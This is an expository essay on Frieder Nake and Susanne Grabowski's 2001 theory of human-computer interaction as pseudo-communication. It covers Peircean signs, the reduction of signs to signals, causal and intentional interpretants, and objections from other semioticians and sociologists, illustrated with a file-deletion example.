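# Nake and Grabowski on human-computer interaction as pseudo-communication

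## The 2001 paper and the theory of signs behind it

In the theory of human–computer interaction, pseudo-communication is an exchange that looks like communication from outside but lacks features that communication needs. Frieder Nake and Susanne Grabowski (2001), in *Human–computer interaction viewed as pseudo-communication*, applied the term to all interactive use of computers, from typing a letter to clicking a button. On their account, two processes run side by side. The user interprets signs in a way that depends on purpose and culture and can change at any moment. The computer processes signals, each of which sets off a fixed operation. The keyboard and screen connect the two processes without merging them.

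Nake and Grabowski claimed that a sign a computer can manipulate, which they called an algorithmic sign, has both an open meaning, which a person gives it, and a fixed meaning, which is the operation it triggers in the machine. Their larger aim was to give informatics, the European name for computer science, a new foundation. They wanted semiotics, the study of signs and how they come to have meaning, to be as important to the field as mathematics.

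### Authors and publication

Nake, a mathematician, exhibited computer-generated drawings in Stuttgart in 1965, the year computer art first reached the public. According to Leonardo's biographical page *Frieder Nake*, he was already a recognised pioneer of the field by 1967, when he took a doctorate in probability theory. After posts in Toronto and Vancouver, he became a full professor of computer science at the University of Bremen in 1972. According to her University of Bremen biography, Grabowski trained as an early childhood educator, took degrees in social pedagogy and media education, and then worked with Nake as a lecturer and researcher from 1998 to 2006. Her doctoral thesis, *SignSpace. Digital Media in Study Environments*, which Nake co-supervised, followed in 2007. The 2001 paper discusses only one application at any length, digital media in a learning environment, which is in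 her field.

The copy of the paper on a Bremen server is an uncorrected proof from August 2001, with zeros in place of the volume and page numbers. The final version appeared on pages 441 to 447 of *Knowledge-Based Systems*, volume 14, number 8, dated 1 December 2001, according to *Knowledge Based Systems, Volume 14* in the computer science bibliography dblp. Nake's own publication list, *Veröffentlichungen*, gives the same volume and pages. Clarisse Sieckenius de Souza, a Brazilian computer scientist, opened the issue with "Semiotic approaches to user interface design". Nake and Grabowski credited Peter Bøgh Andersen, another contributor to the issue, with helping to develop the names for the two meanings of an algorithmic sign, and Mihai Nadin, also a contributor, with first calling the computer a "semiotic machine". The paper also builds on a 1994 article in which Nake proposed an alternative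 to seeing people and computers as more or less symmetrical partners.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Nake and Grabowski traced that symmetrical picture to the physical symbol system hypothesis, which they dated to the 1960s and later. The hypothesis came from Allen Newell and Herbert A. Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research. Its best-known statement is their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, printed in March 1976, in which Newell and Simon placed the idea's origin in the mid-1950s.

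A physical symbol system, in their definition, contains symbols, which are physical patterns, expressions, which are symbols joined in some physical arrangement, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Designation and interpretation connect the system to a world. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. For example, a memory address designates a list stored elsewhere when it gives a program access to that list. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process.

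Newell and Simon then proposed that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They called the means sufficient because they thought engineers could organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence, and necessary because they thought any generally intelligent system would turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. The second claim covers people, so the hypothesis implies that human beings behave symbolically because they have the characteristics of a physical symbol system. As evidence, Newell and Simon cited two decades of programs that played chess or solved puzzles, and psychological studies in which people thought aloud while solving problems and researchers wrote programs to reproduce their steps. They called the hypothesis empirical and allowed that it could be false.

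Nake and Grabowski reduced this to the claim that humans and computers are merely two cases of information processing systems. The summary is fair as far as it goes, but the hypothesis concerns the conditions of intelligence, not what happens between a user and a program. Someone could accept the hypothesis and still deny that a person who edits a file is communicating with the editor. Nake and Grabowski's argument addresses the further step from calling humans and computers the same kind of system to calling them partners in a conversation.

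Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe language models, the text-predicting programs behind today's chatbots, as purely connectionist. These models represent information as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and nothing in their architecture or training explicitly rewards internal symbols. Researchers have nonetheless found that intermediate symbolic representations emerge inside them. This somewhat supports the "necessary" half of the hypothesis, which predicted what analysis would find, whatever the designers intended. It does not settle the matter, because Newell and Simon also required processes that can create any expression and modify it in arbitrary ways, and some symbolic representations fall well short of that. The outcome matters little for Nake and Grabowski's purposes. They dispute the parity of person and machine, and people who believe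 in that parity can state it in terms of vectors as easily as symbols.

Nake and Grabowski took the difference between a living creature and a manufactured machine as obvious. They referred to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, long-standing critics of artificial intelligence, and did not try to refute the hypothesis themselves. Instead, they asked why the idea, which they considered a mistake, had been so attractive to intelligent people. They reasoned that something in the exchange itself must have encouraged it, and that this had to be both the same and different for humans and computers. They proposed the sign, because brains and computers both work on signs, computers with great success, and so an observer easily infers that the two are alike.

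This is a plausible explanation of the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false, since people can arrive at true beliefs in unreliable ways. The argument that it is false depends on the premise about living creatures and machines, and a reader who doubts that premise will find little in the paper to change their mind.

### Peirce's three-part sign

Nake and Grabowski took their theory of signs from the American philosopher Charles S. Peirce. Peirce wrote, in a definition reprinted in *A Perfusion of Signs*, that a sign "stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". So a sign is a relation of three parts. The *representamen* is the perceivable, material part. The *object* is what the sign stands for. The *interpretant* is the meaning that arises when someone interprets the sign.

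*Peirce's Theory of Signs*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a molehill on a lawn. The mound of earth is the representamen. It signifies a mole because moles make mounds of this type, and its colour and size, which vary with the soil and the mole, don't matter. The mole is the object, and the interpretant is the gardener's understanding that a mole is at work under the grass.

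That understanding is itself a sign, which the gardener can interpret as a warning that the lawn will be ruined by June or as a reason to ring the neighbour who owns traps. Peirce called this process, in which signs give rise to further signs, *semiosis*. A small child who looks at the same mound may think of a character in a picture book, so the same representamen can have different meanings. A theory with only two parts, the sign and the thing it stands for, cannot account for that difference, which is why the interpretant matters so much to Nake and Grabowski.

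In the 1860s Peirce held that every sign must produce an interpretant and that every interpretant is a sign, so the chain of interpretants never ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some scholars confine this doctrine to his early work and others find it throughout. Nake and Grabowski cited a text of 1903, from his middle period, and wrote of "unlimited interpretation" on the human side. Their argument depends only on the weaker claim that a person can always go on to interpret a sign differently, so it doesn't require an infinite chain.

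Nake and Grabowski also added their own condition that the sign relation comes about only when a living human is present and creates it, consciously or not, by his or her own activity. Accepting this condition already means accepting that a machine left to itself has no signs in the full sense, so the condition cannot also serve as evidence for that conclusion.

Newell and Simon's "designation" resembles Peirce's sign in having three terms: an expression, an object, and a system whose behaviour depends on the object. Their conflict with Nake and Grabowski is over "interpretation", and the two sides can agree on everything a machine does with a symbol and still disagree about whether to call it interpreting. For Newell and Simon, a machine interprets an expression when it carries out the process that the expression designates. Nake and Grabowski complained in a footnote about the same usage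 among programmers, who call a program an "interpreter" if it reads another program and makes the computer perform the prescribed operations. They allowed machines only the most trivial kind of interpretation, if any, because a prescribed operation leaves nothing open.

### Syntactics, semantics and pragmatics

Semiotics also distinguishes three dimensions of a sign. Suppose a hospital record contains the entry "38.5". *Syntactics* deals with the sign's form. The entry consists of three digits and a point, in an order that the record allows. *Semantics* deals with the sign's relation to objects. The entry stands for a patient's temperature in degrees Celsius. *Pragmatics* deals with the people who use the sign and their interests. A nurse reads the entry as a fever and decides to call a doctor.

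Nake and Grabowski set two other triads beside this one: the familiar series of data, information and knowledge, and what they called the three main goals of informatics.

| Dimension | What it concerns | In the first triad | In the second triad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactics | Form | Data | Correctness of algorithms |
| Semantics | Relation to objects | Information | Efficiency of programs |
| Pragmatics | Users and their purposes | Knowledge | Usability of software |

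Nake and Grabowski concluded from the first triad that computers manipulate only data, and can handle knowledge only when it is reduced to data. On this basis they dismissed artificial intelligence, in passing, as "a non-issue".

The conclusion that a computer handles only data depends on how the terms are defined. In *Data, Information, and Knowledge*, a companion paper of 2002, Nake defined data as the syntactic reduction of a sign and information as its semantic reduction, and tied knowledge to pragmatics. He conceded there that these views were not especially new, and that the nature of the phenomena might rule out any broad and lasting agreement on the terms. The definitions are therefore a proposal about how to use three words. If "data" means the form of a sign without its objects and users, and if a computer has access only to form, then it handles only data. The second condition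 is a claim about machines, and the definitions give no evidence for it.

The three terms of the second triad do not fit equally well. Correctness fits syntactics, since a proof about an algorithm can be checked step by step from its form alone, though the proof does not show that the algorithm was the right one for the hospital. Usability involves users and their purposes. Efficiency is linked to semantics much more loosely. Nake and Grabowski said only that it is "related to the object world", but a programmer can count a program's steps and measure its memory use without knowing what the data stand for. Perhaps they meant that a program is fast or slow only relative to tasks of a realistic size, but they did not say so. Their thesis about pseudo-communication does not depend on this link.

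### The mechanization of mental labour

The interest in signs rests on an older premise of Nake's research group, that the ultimate goal of any software development is to mechanize some specific kind of mental labour. The German phrase is *Maschinisierung von Kopfarbeit*, literally the "machinization" of head work. Nake and Grabowski settled for "mechanization" because "machinization" sounds awkward in English, but they noted that mechanization is only one historical form of the process they meant. Nake had used the phrase in a title as early as 1977, and mental labour is also a theme of his 1984 essay on the interface, translated as *Human-Machine Interface* (2019).

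The premise leads to semiotics. Suppose a developer wants a program to take over a clerk's job of working out a workshop's wages. The developer cannot put the workers, their hours or the clerk's judgement into a computer, only things that stand for them, such as names, numbers and rules. Anything that stands for something else is a sign, so mechanizing mental labour always begins by representing part of the world with signs.

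The premise is too sweeping as a statement about "any" software. It fits payroll programs and route planners, but it is hard to name the mental labour that a video game takes over. The group's argument still holds for games, because they too can work only on things that stand for other things.

Nake and Grabowski's argument is conceptual. Their seven-page paper contains propositions, definitions and a short table that contrasts signals with signs, but no experiments, user observations or measurements. They did not test their "main hypothesis", that one can understand software only as a process of signs with two kinds of meaning. They also said that current semiotics describes problems and does not directly supply solutions. They preferred to draw conclusions through dialectics rather than logic, and by dialectics they meant reasoning from two opposed forces to what is likely to emerge from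 them.

Unlike Nake and Grabowski, Newell and Simon regarded each new program as an experiment and held that only empirical evidence could count scientifically for or against their hypothesis. Successful programs could not refute Nake and Grabowski, who never denied that computers succeed. A critic has to ask whether their distinctions are sound and whether their 2001 description of what a computer does with a sign is still accurate.

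## How a sign becomes a signal inside the computer

Nake and Grabowski held that a thing or process in the world must go through three reductions before a computer can work on it. People carry out these reductions when they design a program.

### The three reductions

The *semiotic reduction* replaces things with descriptions. Suppose a woman writing a letter on a computer can't print it and doesn't know why. The designer of the word processor could put a word for her confusion, "help", into the program, but not the confusion itself.

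The *syntactic reduction* strips the description of its denotations (what the word refers to) and connotations (what it suggests). Only four letters in a certain order remain, so nothing distinguishes this "help" from the one a swimmer shouts from a river.

The *algorithmic reduction* turns this form into something computable, leaving only data and algorithms. ASCII, a standard code for English text, assigns a number to each character, so the four letters become 104, 101, 108 and 112. The designer also writes a rule for these numbers, which might compare them with a stored list of commands and display a page of the manual if they match one.

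When the woman types the word, the machine receives only numbers. Nake and Grabowski write: "It is not the meaning that we type into our file". If she types in capitals, the machine receives 72, 69, 76 and 80. She sees the same word, perhaps with more urgency, but the program finds no match unless the designer has added another rule, such as adding 32 to the number of every capital letter before the comparison. The reductions discard the fact that two forms have the same meaning, so a designer has to write rules about form to restore whatever part of that sameness the program needs.

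Nake and Grabowski thought this loss was unavoidable because a program can only carry out computable functions. A computable function is one whose values a fixed procedure can work out step by step, with no doubt about what to do next. They added in a footnote that the reductions are, more generally, transformations, and look like reductions only from some perspectives. The footnote deserves more weight than they gave it, because the coded word "help" can open a manual, which the same word on a sheet of paper cannot do.

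### The signal and its two interpretants

Because the coded word makes something happen, Nake and Grabowski wrote that a new sign emerges at the end of the process. Its representamen is usually a physically transformed version of the original sign's representamen. Its object is now an operation of the machine, and its interpretant tends to coincide with that object because the machine only carries out the operation. They called this kind of sign a *signal*. In the example, the numbers 104, 101, 108 and 112 stand for displaying the manual page and have no other meaning.

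The fixed meaning of a signal is its *causal interpretant*, and the open meaning that a person gives the same sign is its *intentional interpretant*. The woman who types "help" may want instructions for the printer, or she may be typing the word in despair, but the causal interpretant is the same in both cases. Nake recalled in *Das algorithmische Zeichen* ("The Algorithmic Sign", 2001) that these terms came out of his conversations with the linguist Andersen at Aarhus University in 2000.

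In that paper Nake explained more fully how the two kinds of meaning are related. A person interprets by creating and selecting a context, and so chooses one of many possible meanings. A computer only finds the one meaning that the scheme already provides, and its context, computability, never changes. Nake called this limit case of interpretation *determination*, and remarked that we would be dissatisfied with a computer that behaved otherwise.

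Computers do respond to context in a narrower sense. In many programming languages the plus sign adds numbers but joins pieces of text, so 2 + 3 gives 5 and "2" + "3" gives "23". Programmers call this overloading. Nake acknowledged that the machine can relate one representamen to different objects, but only in ways someone has fixed beforehand. A person can also give the plus sign a new use, such as typing a row of them to decorate a title because they look like small crosses.

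The two 2001 papers divide the sign slightly differently. Nake's example in the German paper is the folder icon on a screen. The representamen is a patch of light, the object is a directory of files, and the interpretant might be that everything he needs for an essay is in there. He treats the representamen and the object as the same for user and machine and splits only the interpretant, leaving other splits for later. In the English paper, the machine's object is an operation, which differs from what the icon stands for to the user.

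Whether the sign's object is the directory or the act of opening it affects Nake and Grabowski's definition of the algorithmic sign. If the directory is the object for both user and machine, they share one sign with two interpretants, as the definition says. But then object and interpretant do not coincide in the machine, because its interpretant is the act of opening the directory. If the object is the act of opening, they do coincide, but user and machine have two signs with a common representamen. The contrast between open and fixed meaning holds in both cases, but "one sign, two interpretants" is a simplification.

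### Calculated and calculating signs

Nake and Grabowski also described the sign on a computer as both calculated and calculating. It is calculated because an algorithmic process produced it, and calculating because it stands for an algorithmic process that someone can start. For example, one program puts the line "Printing" on the manual page, and a click on that line starts another program. Nake and Grabowski thought users take the visible shape for the whole sign, and so come to believe that the word on the screen does the calculating.

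Nake made a similar point about whole programs, which he described as both text and machine. A program can't be treated as only one of the two, because it has no physical switch and can't be recited like an ordinary text. It works as a machine only when a computer executes its text.

Nake and Grabowski adopted Nadin's term "semiotic machine" in this sense. They set it beside the mathematician Felix Hausdorff's description of the human being as the semiotic animal, but they did not mean that computers and humans interpret signs alike. In their view, someone who studies only the computer's functions finds a machine like any other, a means of transforming something. Its semiotic character becomes apparent when one studies how people use it.

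### The slider

In *The Interface as Sign and as Aesthetic Event* (2004), Nake and Grabowski worked through an example in which a user moves a slider. Matthias Krauss, a graduate student, wrote the program, DeviceX, overnight after a discussion of Manfred Mohr's paintings. Mohr derives his coloured shapes from a six-dimensional cube. DeviceX shows one such picture on the left and, on the right, its coloured areas as squares of equal size, arranged according to which areas are neighbours. As the user drags a small picture from one side to the other, it gradually changes from the left-hand version into the right-hand one.

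The slider's position gives a number x, which is 0 at the far left and 1 at the far right. The program then computes a new picture:

P(x) = (1 − x)P(0) + xP(1)

Here P(0) is the left-hand picture and P(1) the right-hand one. Suppose that a point has grey level 40 on the left and 200 on the right. At x = 0.25 the program computes 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 200 = 30 + 50 = 80. Halfway across, the result is 120. (The areas in DeviceX keep their colours and change their shapes, so the real program more likely blends the positions of corners, but the arithmetic is the same.)

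For the program, x is the representamen and the computed picture is the object. Each x allows exactly one result, so Nake and Grabowski concluded that the interpretant coincides with the object. At this point in the picture, 0.25 yields 80 and has no further meaning.

For the viewer, the finished picture is a new representamen. She may see a square coming out from behind another shape, or try to guess the rule that connects the two sides. Nake and Grabowski watched students play with the device and work out that the slider turned one picture into the other. They suggested that after the first few movements, what the picture stands for stays nearly the same for a viewer, while her interpretant keeps changing. The program computes grey level 80 on every pass, but when she drags the slider back, that grey can mean something new to her because she now knows what lies to the right of it.

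The example is good evidence that the program's side is fixed, but weaker evidence that object and interpretant coincide. Even if x allows only one result, what x stands for and what x means may still differ. One could just as well say that x stands for the position of the slider and that the picture is its interpretant.

A computer may translate the sentence "Spot is a dog" into the logical formula Dog(Spot). In *Representation in semiotics and in computer science* (1997), Winfried Nöth, a semiotician at the University of Kassel, counted this translation as semiosis and the formula as the interpretant, because for Peirce an interpretant is always a new sign. The rules of translation are fixed, but the object (the dog) and the interpretant (the formula) are different things. Nake and Grabowski could accept this and keep most of their argument, which depends far more on fixed meaning than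 on the object and interpretant coinciding, but they would need a new definition of the signal.

### Surface and subface

In *Surface, Interface, Subface*, Nake (2008) called the screen the *surface* of such a picture and the display buffer, the part of memory that holds the image data, its *subface*. In the slider example, the patch of grey is on the surface and the number 80 is in the subface. The viewer sees the grey but cannot access the number, which the program changes without any access to the grey.

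One of Nake's own works shows the difference that a subface makes. His *Homage à Paul Klee* of 1965 is a static line drawing. For an exhibition in Bremen in 2004, he and his collaborators made an interactive version in which the program treats each line as a spring. When a visitor pulls a corner with an electronic pen, the attached lines follow. Visitors can't see the springs and learn of them only from the way the lines move. Because the springs are more than a stored image, "subface" has to cover more than the display buffer to fit this example.

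In *Surface, Interface, Subface*, Nake matched the surface with the intentional interpretant and the subface with the causal interpretant, but warned that he meant a correspondence, not an identity. The warning is necessary because a lit screen is a representamen, something that a viewer interprets, and the number in the buffer is something that the machine operates on, not the operation. Surface and subface also both belong to the machine, as Nake noted, so the boundary between them is not the boundary between human and computer. The intentional interpretant, by contrast, belongs to the person.

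### Whether a signal is a sign

Nake and Grabowski called the signal a "new sign type", but their table of comparisons opposes signal to sign in eight pairs, including cause and sense, computation and interpretation, and quantity and quality. A signal can hardly be both a type of sign and the opposite of one. The same difficulty appears in the German paper, where Nake called signals a special kind of sign but also wrote that a sign has three places outside the computer and only one inside it. A signal with only one place would be a bare physical pattern, without an object and an interpretant that could coincide.

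The most sensible reading treats the signal as a limit case of the sign, just as Nake treated determination as a limit case. A circle is an ellipse whose two foci coincide, although people often contrast circles with ellipses. In the same way, a signal can be a sign whose object and interpretant coincide, even though the table contrasts it with what the 2001 paper calls "the sign proper". By 2004 Nake and Grabowski had settled on roughly this view, defining signals as signs with a trivial interpretant and calling the computer's activity a restricted sign process.

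The algorithmic sign has two interpretants only if a signal is itself a sign. In that case, the computer has some part in sign processes, however small. Otherwise, the algorithmic sign has one interpretant and a mechanical effect, and the thesis is just the familiar claim that symbols mean nothing to a computer.

The second option fits badly with Nake and Grabowski's condition that a sign relation arises only when a living human is present. A backup program running at night in an empty office still responds to signals. They could answer that people wrote the program and will use the files, but then "present" means very little. Nake's position in the German paper seems more consistent. There he accepted the computer as a second interpreting party, though somewhat against his own prejudices and only in a very restricted sense.

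### Objections from within semiotics

Other readers of Peirce distinguish less sharply between people and machines. In *Sign machines in the framework of Semiotics Unbounded*, Nöth (2008) appealed to Peirce's *synechism*, the doctrine that mind and matter are continuous. On this view, a machine's participation in semiosis is a matter of degree.

Nöth discussed the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Nöth agreed that the man does not understand the characters, but argued that he still uses other kinds of signs. Peirce distinguished icons, which signify by resemblance; indices, which signify by a real connection with their object; and symbols, which signify by convention. The man uses icons when he matches a character with a card, and indices when he puts characters in order as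 the book instructs.

A computer does the same, according to Nöth. In the "help" example, the program matches 104, 101, 108 and 112 with an identical pattern in its list, and a memory address then points to the manual page. Nöth called such icons and indices internal because their objects are states of the machine or its input. A computer cannot interpret symbols that refer to the world because it has no earlier acquaintance with the things they denote, which Peirce called collateral observation. For the man in the room, too, the characters remain "mere signals which do not become signs".

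Nake and Grabowski could accept nearly all of this. Matching two patterns is a determined operation, so internal icons and indices could count as the inner workings of the causal interpretant. They might add that a processor only subtracts one number from another and tests for zero, and that the resemblance exists for the people who designed the test. But brain cells can be described just as mechanically. Nake and Grabowski wrote that signs are what "the brain is working on", whereas Peirce, in a passage that Nöth quotes, wrote that his faculty of discussion was as much in his inkstand as in his brain, since he could not go on without either. Nake and Grabowski's argument is stronger where they speak of the whole living creature, with a body and an interest in staying alive.

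Nöth also largely agrees with Nake and Grabowski about deterministic machines. He concluded that these machines, which have no purposes of their own, achieve only "quasi-semiosis". *Mechanisms, Deduction, and Semiosis* (Legris and Olezza, 2024) describes Peirce's interest in whether the logical machines of the late nineteenth century could carry out the authentic sign processes that deduction requires. Peirce denied genuine semiosis to the Jacquard loom, an automatic weaving machine, and to a thermometer that switches a heater on and off.

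Nake and Grabowski disagree with Nöth about machines that learn. Nöth saw rudiments of semiosis in programs that correct themselves and in robots that learn by trial and error, and thought that only a dualist would refuse to imagine more. Nake and Grabowski wrote that computers will never think in any comprehensive sense. They could correctly reply that a learning program still computes a function. But they also described the machine's meanings as prescribed, which is a different claim. A learning program's output can follow strictly from its input and internal state even though nobody decided in advance what each input should trigger.

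*C. S. Peirce and Computation as Automatable Semiosis* (Irvine, 2016) placed computers in a long history of technologies for human signs and described computational processes as "implementations of automated semiosis". One of Irvine's main cases is Samuel Morse's telegraph, which broke written signs down into electrical pulses and let people reassemble them at a distance. In international Morse code the letter h is four dots. The four dots, the ink mark and the number 104 can all be tokens, or particular instances, of the same letter. On this account the letter is still inside the machine, in a new material, and "reduction" is a misleading word for the change.

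Nake and Grabowski already concede much of this in their footnote about transformation. They could point out that a telegraph wire carries a message's tokens without interpreting them, and that the operators supply the meaning. A computer does more than a wire, because it produces new signs from old ones. But Irvine held that a process can in principle be automated if its results are formally necessary, and Nake called such processes determination.

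The remaining dispute is whether a necessary step can count as semiosis, and so whether an interpretant must be open. Nake and Grabowski thought it must be, because they took the experience of freedom to be the essence of interpretation. Peirce's definition partly supports them. It requires somebody to whom the sign stands for something, but not that this person be free to take the sign differently.

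Gerry Stahl raised a different objection in *Software Semiotics* in August 1998, after a group had met four times to discuss these ideas with Nake. Stahl argued against an endless chain of signs that refer only to other signs. Stahl noted that for Peirce the chain ends in *habits*, and took these to rest on unspoken knowledge that people gain by living in a physical and social world. Nake and Grabowski's insistence on a living human fits well with this view.

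Habits, however, make the human side look less open than "unlimited interpretation" suggests. A practised typist who saves her work every few minutes may press the keys as regularly as the program responds to them. Nake and Grabowski's best answer is that she can still stop and think again, for instance if she remembers that saving will overwrite yesterday's version. The program will save the file whenever she presses the keys, unless a programmer has provided for that case.

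## Why the exchange is said not to be communication

Programmers usually plan for a user deleting a file. When the user presses the delete key, many programs display a question and wait for an answer. Nake and Grabowski hold that this exchange is not a conversation, although it looks like a short one.

### One deletion, step by step

Suppose a woman selects a file named "letter" and presses the delete key. For her, the key press is a sign. It may mean that she has given up on the letter, or that she has sent it and wants to tidy up. The keyboard turns the press into a code, and from then on the computer has only a signal. The program fetches a stored sentence, inserts the file's name, and changes the colour of several thousand pixels on the screen.

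The woman reads the prompt "Delete 'letter'?" Nake and Grabowski held that people cannot help reading such signals as signs, which they immediately relate to their own purposes. She may take the prompt as a formality or a warning, and wonder whether this was the letter to the bank. When she clicks "Yes", the program receives the position of the click as two numbers, checks that they fall inside the button's rectangle, and removes the file's entry from a list. She now considers the letter gone, though on many systems the text stays on the disk until something overwrites it.

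Nake and Grabowski drew two conclusions about such exchanges. The first is that the thing exchanged changes twice, from sign to signal on the way in and back to sign on the way out, and someone who watches only the screen notices neither change. The second, more radical conclusion is that "nothing is really exchanged", because the sign belongs entirely to the person and the signal entirely to the computer. They therefore described two independent agents, each adapting to the other as part of its environment, rather than something travelling from A to B. They called the connection between the user's sign process and the computer's signal process a *coupling*. In their view, the input comes closest to a real exchange because the machine turns each key press directly into a code, whereas the output is wide open to interpretation.

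The conclusion that nothing is really exchanged between the woman and her computer does not distinguish computer use from conversation, because it would also apply to two friends talking on the telephone. Only an electrical pattern travels down the wire, and each friend has to work out what the other means. The difference has to lie at the receiving end, where a friend begins a second open interpretation and a computer carries out a fixed operation. Computer use therefore couples a sign process with a signal process, rather than with a second sign process as in conversation.

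### Right and wrong at the same time

Nake and Grabowski wrote that people who speak of communication with a computer are "right and wrong at the same time", and the term "pseudo-communication" reflects both judgments. These people are right because the exchange looks quite similar to people communicating, to an observer who sees the woman and the program take turns, each turn fitting the one before. They are wrong because she pursues an interest and the program follows a routine. Nake and Grabowski thought this difference so fundamental that it was "silly" to look for any similarity between the two.

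They supported their view of the whole arrangement with a 1997 article by the computer scientist Peter Wegner, "Why interaction is more powerful than algorithms". A classical algorithm receives its input at the start and delivers its result at the end. An interactive program receives further input while it runs, and that input can depend on what the program has already displayed. Nobody can work out from the program alone whether the file "letter" will exist in a minute, because that depends on which button the woman clicks.

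Nake and Grabowski adopted Wegner's shift from computability to interaction as the central idea of computer science. They concluded that designers must treat the person and the software as one open system. In their view, the system is open only because the person can do something unexpected at any moment, not because use physically changes the algorithm.

Wegner's claim helps explain why the woman and the program can do more together than the program can alone, but it gives no reason to call their exchange "pseudo". Two programs that send each other data while they run also interact in this sense, as do two people in conversation.

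### The missing features

Nake and Grabowski say that the exchange between person and computer "lacks essential features of communication", but they never list these features. Nake's other writings suggest what the features might be.

In the 1984 essay on the interface, Nake argued that the exchange is highly asymmetrical, because what is information for the user is only data for the machine. Inside the program, the woman's "Yes" makes the computer take one branch instead of another. Nake compared the interface to a place where a wide road narrows. But he also granted that data gain a meaning for the computer, though it is narrower than the user's and fixed in advance by the programmer. Since the computer's data do have some meaning, the feature missing from the exchange must be meaning that nobody has fixed beforehand.

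The same essay calls dialogue the elementary form of communication and says that unity of place, time and participants originally characterised it. Nake pointed out that a letter needs no shared time and a telephone call no shared place, so these unities cannot be essential. He argued that the computer also breaks up the unity of the participants, because a program now does something that looks like one partner's thinking.

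Nake took a more demanding condition from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He described it in his essay on surface and subface in *Paradoxes of Interactivity* (2008), edited by Seifert, Kim and Moore. In Nake's reading, which he called naïve, Habermas distinguished three ways a subject can relate to an object. The subject can change the object with a tool or describe it with language. In interaction, the subject accepts the object as being of its own kind and capacity, and the two cooperate as equals. Nake concluded that only humans interact in the true sense of the word.

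Nake illustrated this with a scene from 1963 or 1964. An engineer and a young mathematician are using a computer to study the vibrations of a metal sheet, and each run takes up to five minutes. While they wait, they talk about philosophy, politics and the latest jazz concert, and over two or three months they become friends. At the machine, they only set some starting values and look up a few numbers. Nake called the situation "heavily interactive", but nearly all the interaction was between the two men.

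Equality is too strict a condition for communication. A mother communicates with a two-year-old whose capacities are far below her own, and a guard can give orders to a prisoner he does not accept as an equal. A weaker condition would be that each side treats the other as someone who can mean and understand things. The deletion program fails this condition too, because it does not treat the woman as anything.

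The woman and the program do interact under a broader definition by the philosopher Mario Bunge, which Uwe Seifert presented in the introduction to the same volume. Under this definition, x acts on y if y's history in the presence of x differs from its history in the absence of x, and two things interact if each acts on the other. The woman's click changes the list of files, and the question on the screen makes her pause. But the moon and the earth also interact in this sense, so the definition, while useful for a general theory of action, is far too broad to capture communication.

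The most useful candidate for a missing feature comes from the 2001 paper itself, where Nake and Grabowski wrote that the meaning of a signal "cannot be debated". If a colleague asked the woman whether to delete the letter, she could ask, "Do you mean for good, or only from this folder?", but the program gives her only two buttons. In *People interact through computers not with them* (1989), Bench-Capon and McEnery similarly observed that when people misunderstand each other, they have many ways to revise what they said earlier so that it can still be of some use. When the misunderstanding was with a computer, they advised users to abort and start again from a point they understood. One can therefore apply the thesis to a particular system by checking whether the system and its user can sort out a misunderstanding between them.

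### Who is on the other side

Nake argued in 1984 that the communication is usually between the user and the programmer, with the computer and its program as their means. He considered "human-machine communication" a distorted appearance of this social process. In his view, the user enters a badly broken dialogue with a group of people who know nothing of the occasion and have prepared questions and answers in advance. He explained that the computer looks like a partner because it changes the data it receives, whereas a telephone passes on what it receives.

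Bench-Capon and McEnery, two computer scientists in Liverpool, reached much the same view from the theory of speech acts, which studies what people do by saying something. They compared a program's messages to public notices such as "No Smoking", whose writers and readers have to imagine each other. One of their examples is a message telling the user to type "Q" to quit and "X" to exit. A newcomer could easily take these for the same thing. To know that only "X" saves the changes, a user needs some idea of how programmers use the two words, and a theory of what the computer intends doesn't help. They regarded the computer as a passive medium, like the board a notice is painted on. They allowed that a future system might need a real model of its user to choose its own wording, but they thought this was far beyond the systems of 1989.

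De Souza's theory, semiotic engineering, also treats an interface as a message from designers to users. This message is unusual because it sends and receives further messages when it runs. Nake and Grabowski praised her for working out how signs on a computer seem to produce signs themselves.

These accounts explain the output better than the input. A programmer did write the words on the woman's screen, and wrote them for people like her, but left a gap for a name that she chose herself. A painted notice board could not include that name. Her answer is harder to fit in, because no programmer will ever learn that she clicked "Yes". A letter to a friend can bring a reply, but her click deletes a file without informing anyone. At most, then, there is communication in one direction, from the programmers to her. In the 2001 paper, by contrast, the input is the nearest thing to an exchange.

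The two papers are compatible, but their emphasis differs. In 1984 Nake described a real but broken communication between people. In the 2001 paper, the programmers hardly appear before the conclusion, and the main subject is the apparent communication between person and machine. A reader who knows only the later paper might think that nobody communicates when somebody uses a computer.

The sociologist Werner Rammert disputed the strict division between people and machines on which both papers rely. In his chapter for Seifert and colleagues, he used almost the same example. When a machine asks back, "Do you really want to delete the document?", he saw the beginning of a new kind of relation, in which software takes over the roles of communicators and coordinators. He proposed three levels of agency that apply to people and machines alike:

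- *Causality* means making a difference. A bank clerk and a cash machine both hand over the money.
- *Contingency* means being able to act differently, from selecting among prepared options to generating new actions.
- *Intentionality* means action that people describe and coordinate in terms of beliefs and aims. Rammert allowed that a chess program cannot literally intend to win, but engineers can build it as if it did.

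People do not always act on the highest level. Rammert estimated that only five per cent of human activities involve reflected intentions. It is hard to see how anyone could measure this, but users commonly click "Yes" without reading the question. The deletion program just about reaches the second level, since it selects one of two prepared options.

Rammert also argued that the meaning of an act depends on what follows. A wink was part of a flirtation if the other person winks back and the first one laughs, but it was probably a nervous twitch if both look away in embarrassment. By this standard the woman's exchange with the program has the form of a question and an answer, whatever happens inside the machine. *A discourse-based approach to human-computer communication*, a 2006 article in *Semiotica*, likewise defended a single sense of "dialogue" that covers both conversations between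 people and the use of computers.

A small change to the program shows the limits of this argument. Suppose a prankster replaces the stored sentence with 'Keep "letter"?' The woman clicks "Yes", and the program deletes the file. The sequence has the form of a question and an answer only for her, because nothing in the program depends on what the sentence means. Rammert's levels are a good answer to the claim that any comparison of people and machines is silly, and they let researchers investigate case by case what was a matter of principle, but this case still favours Nake and Grabowski.

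### Politeness to computers

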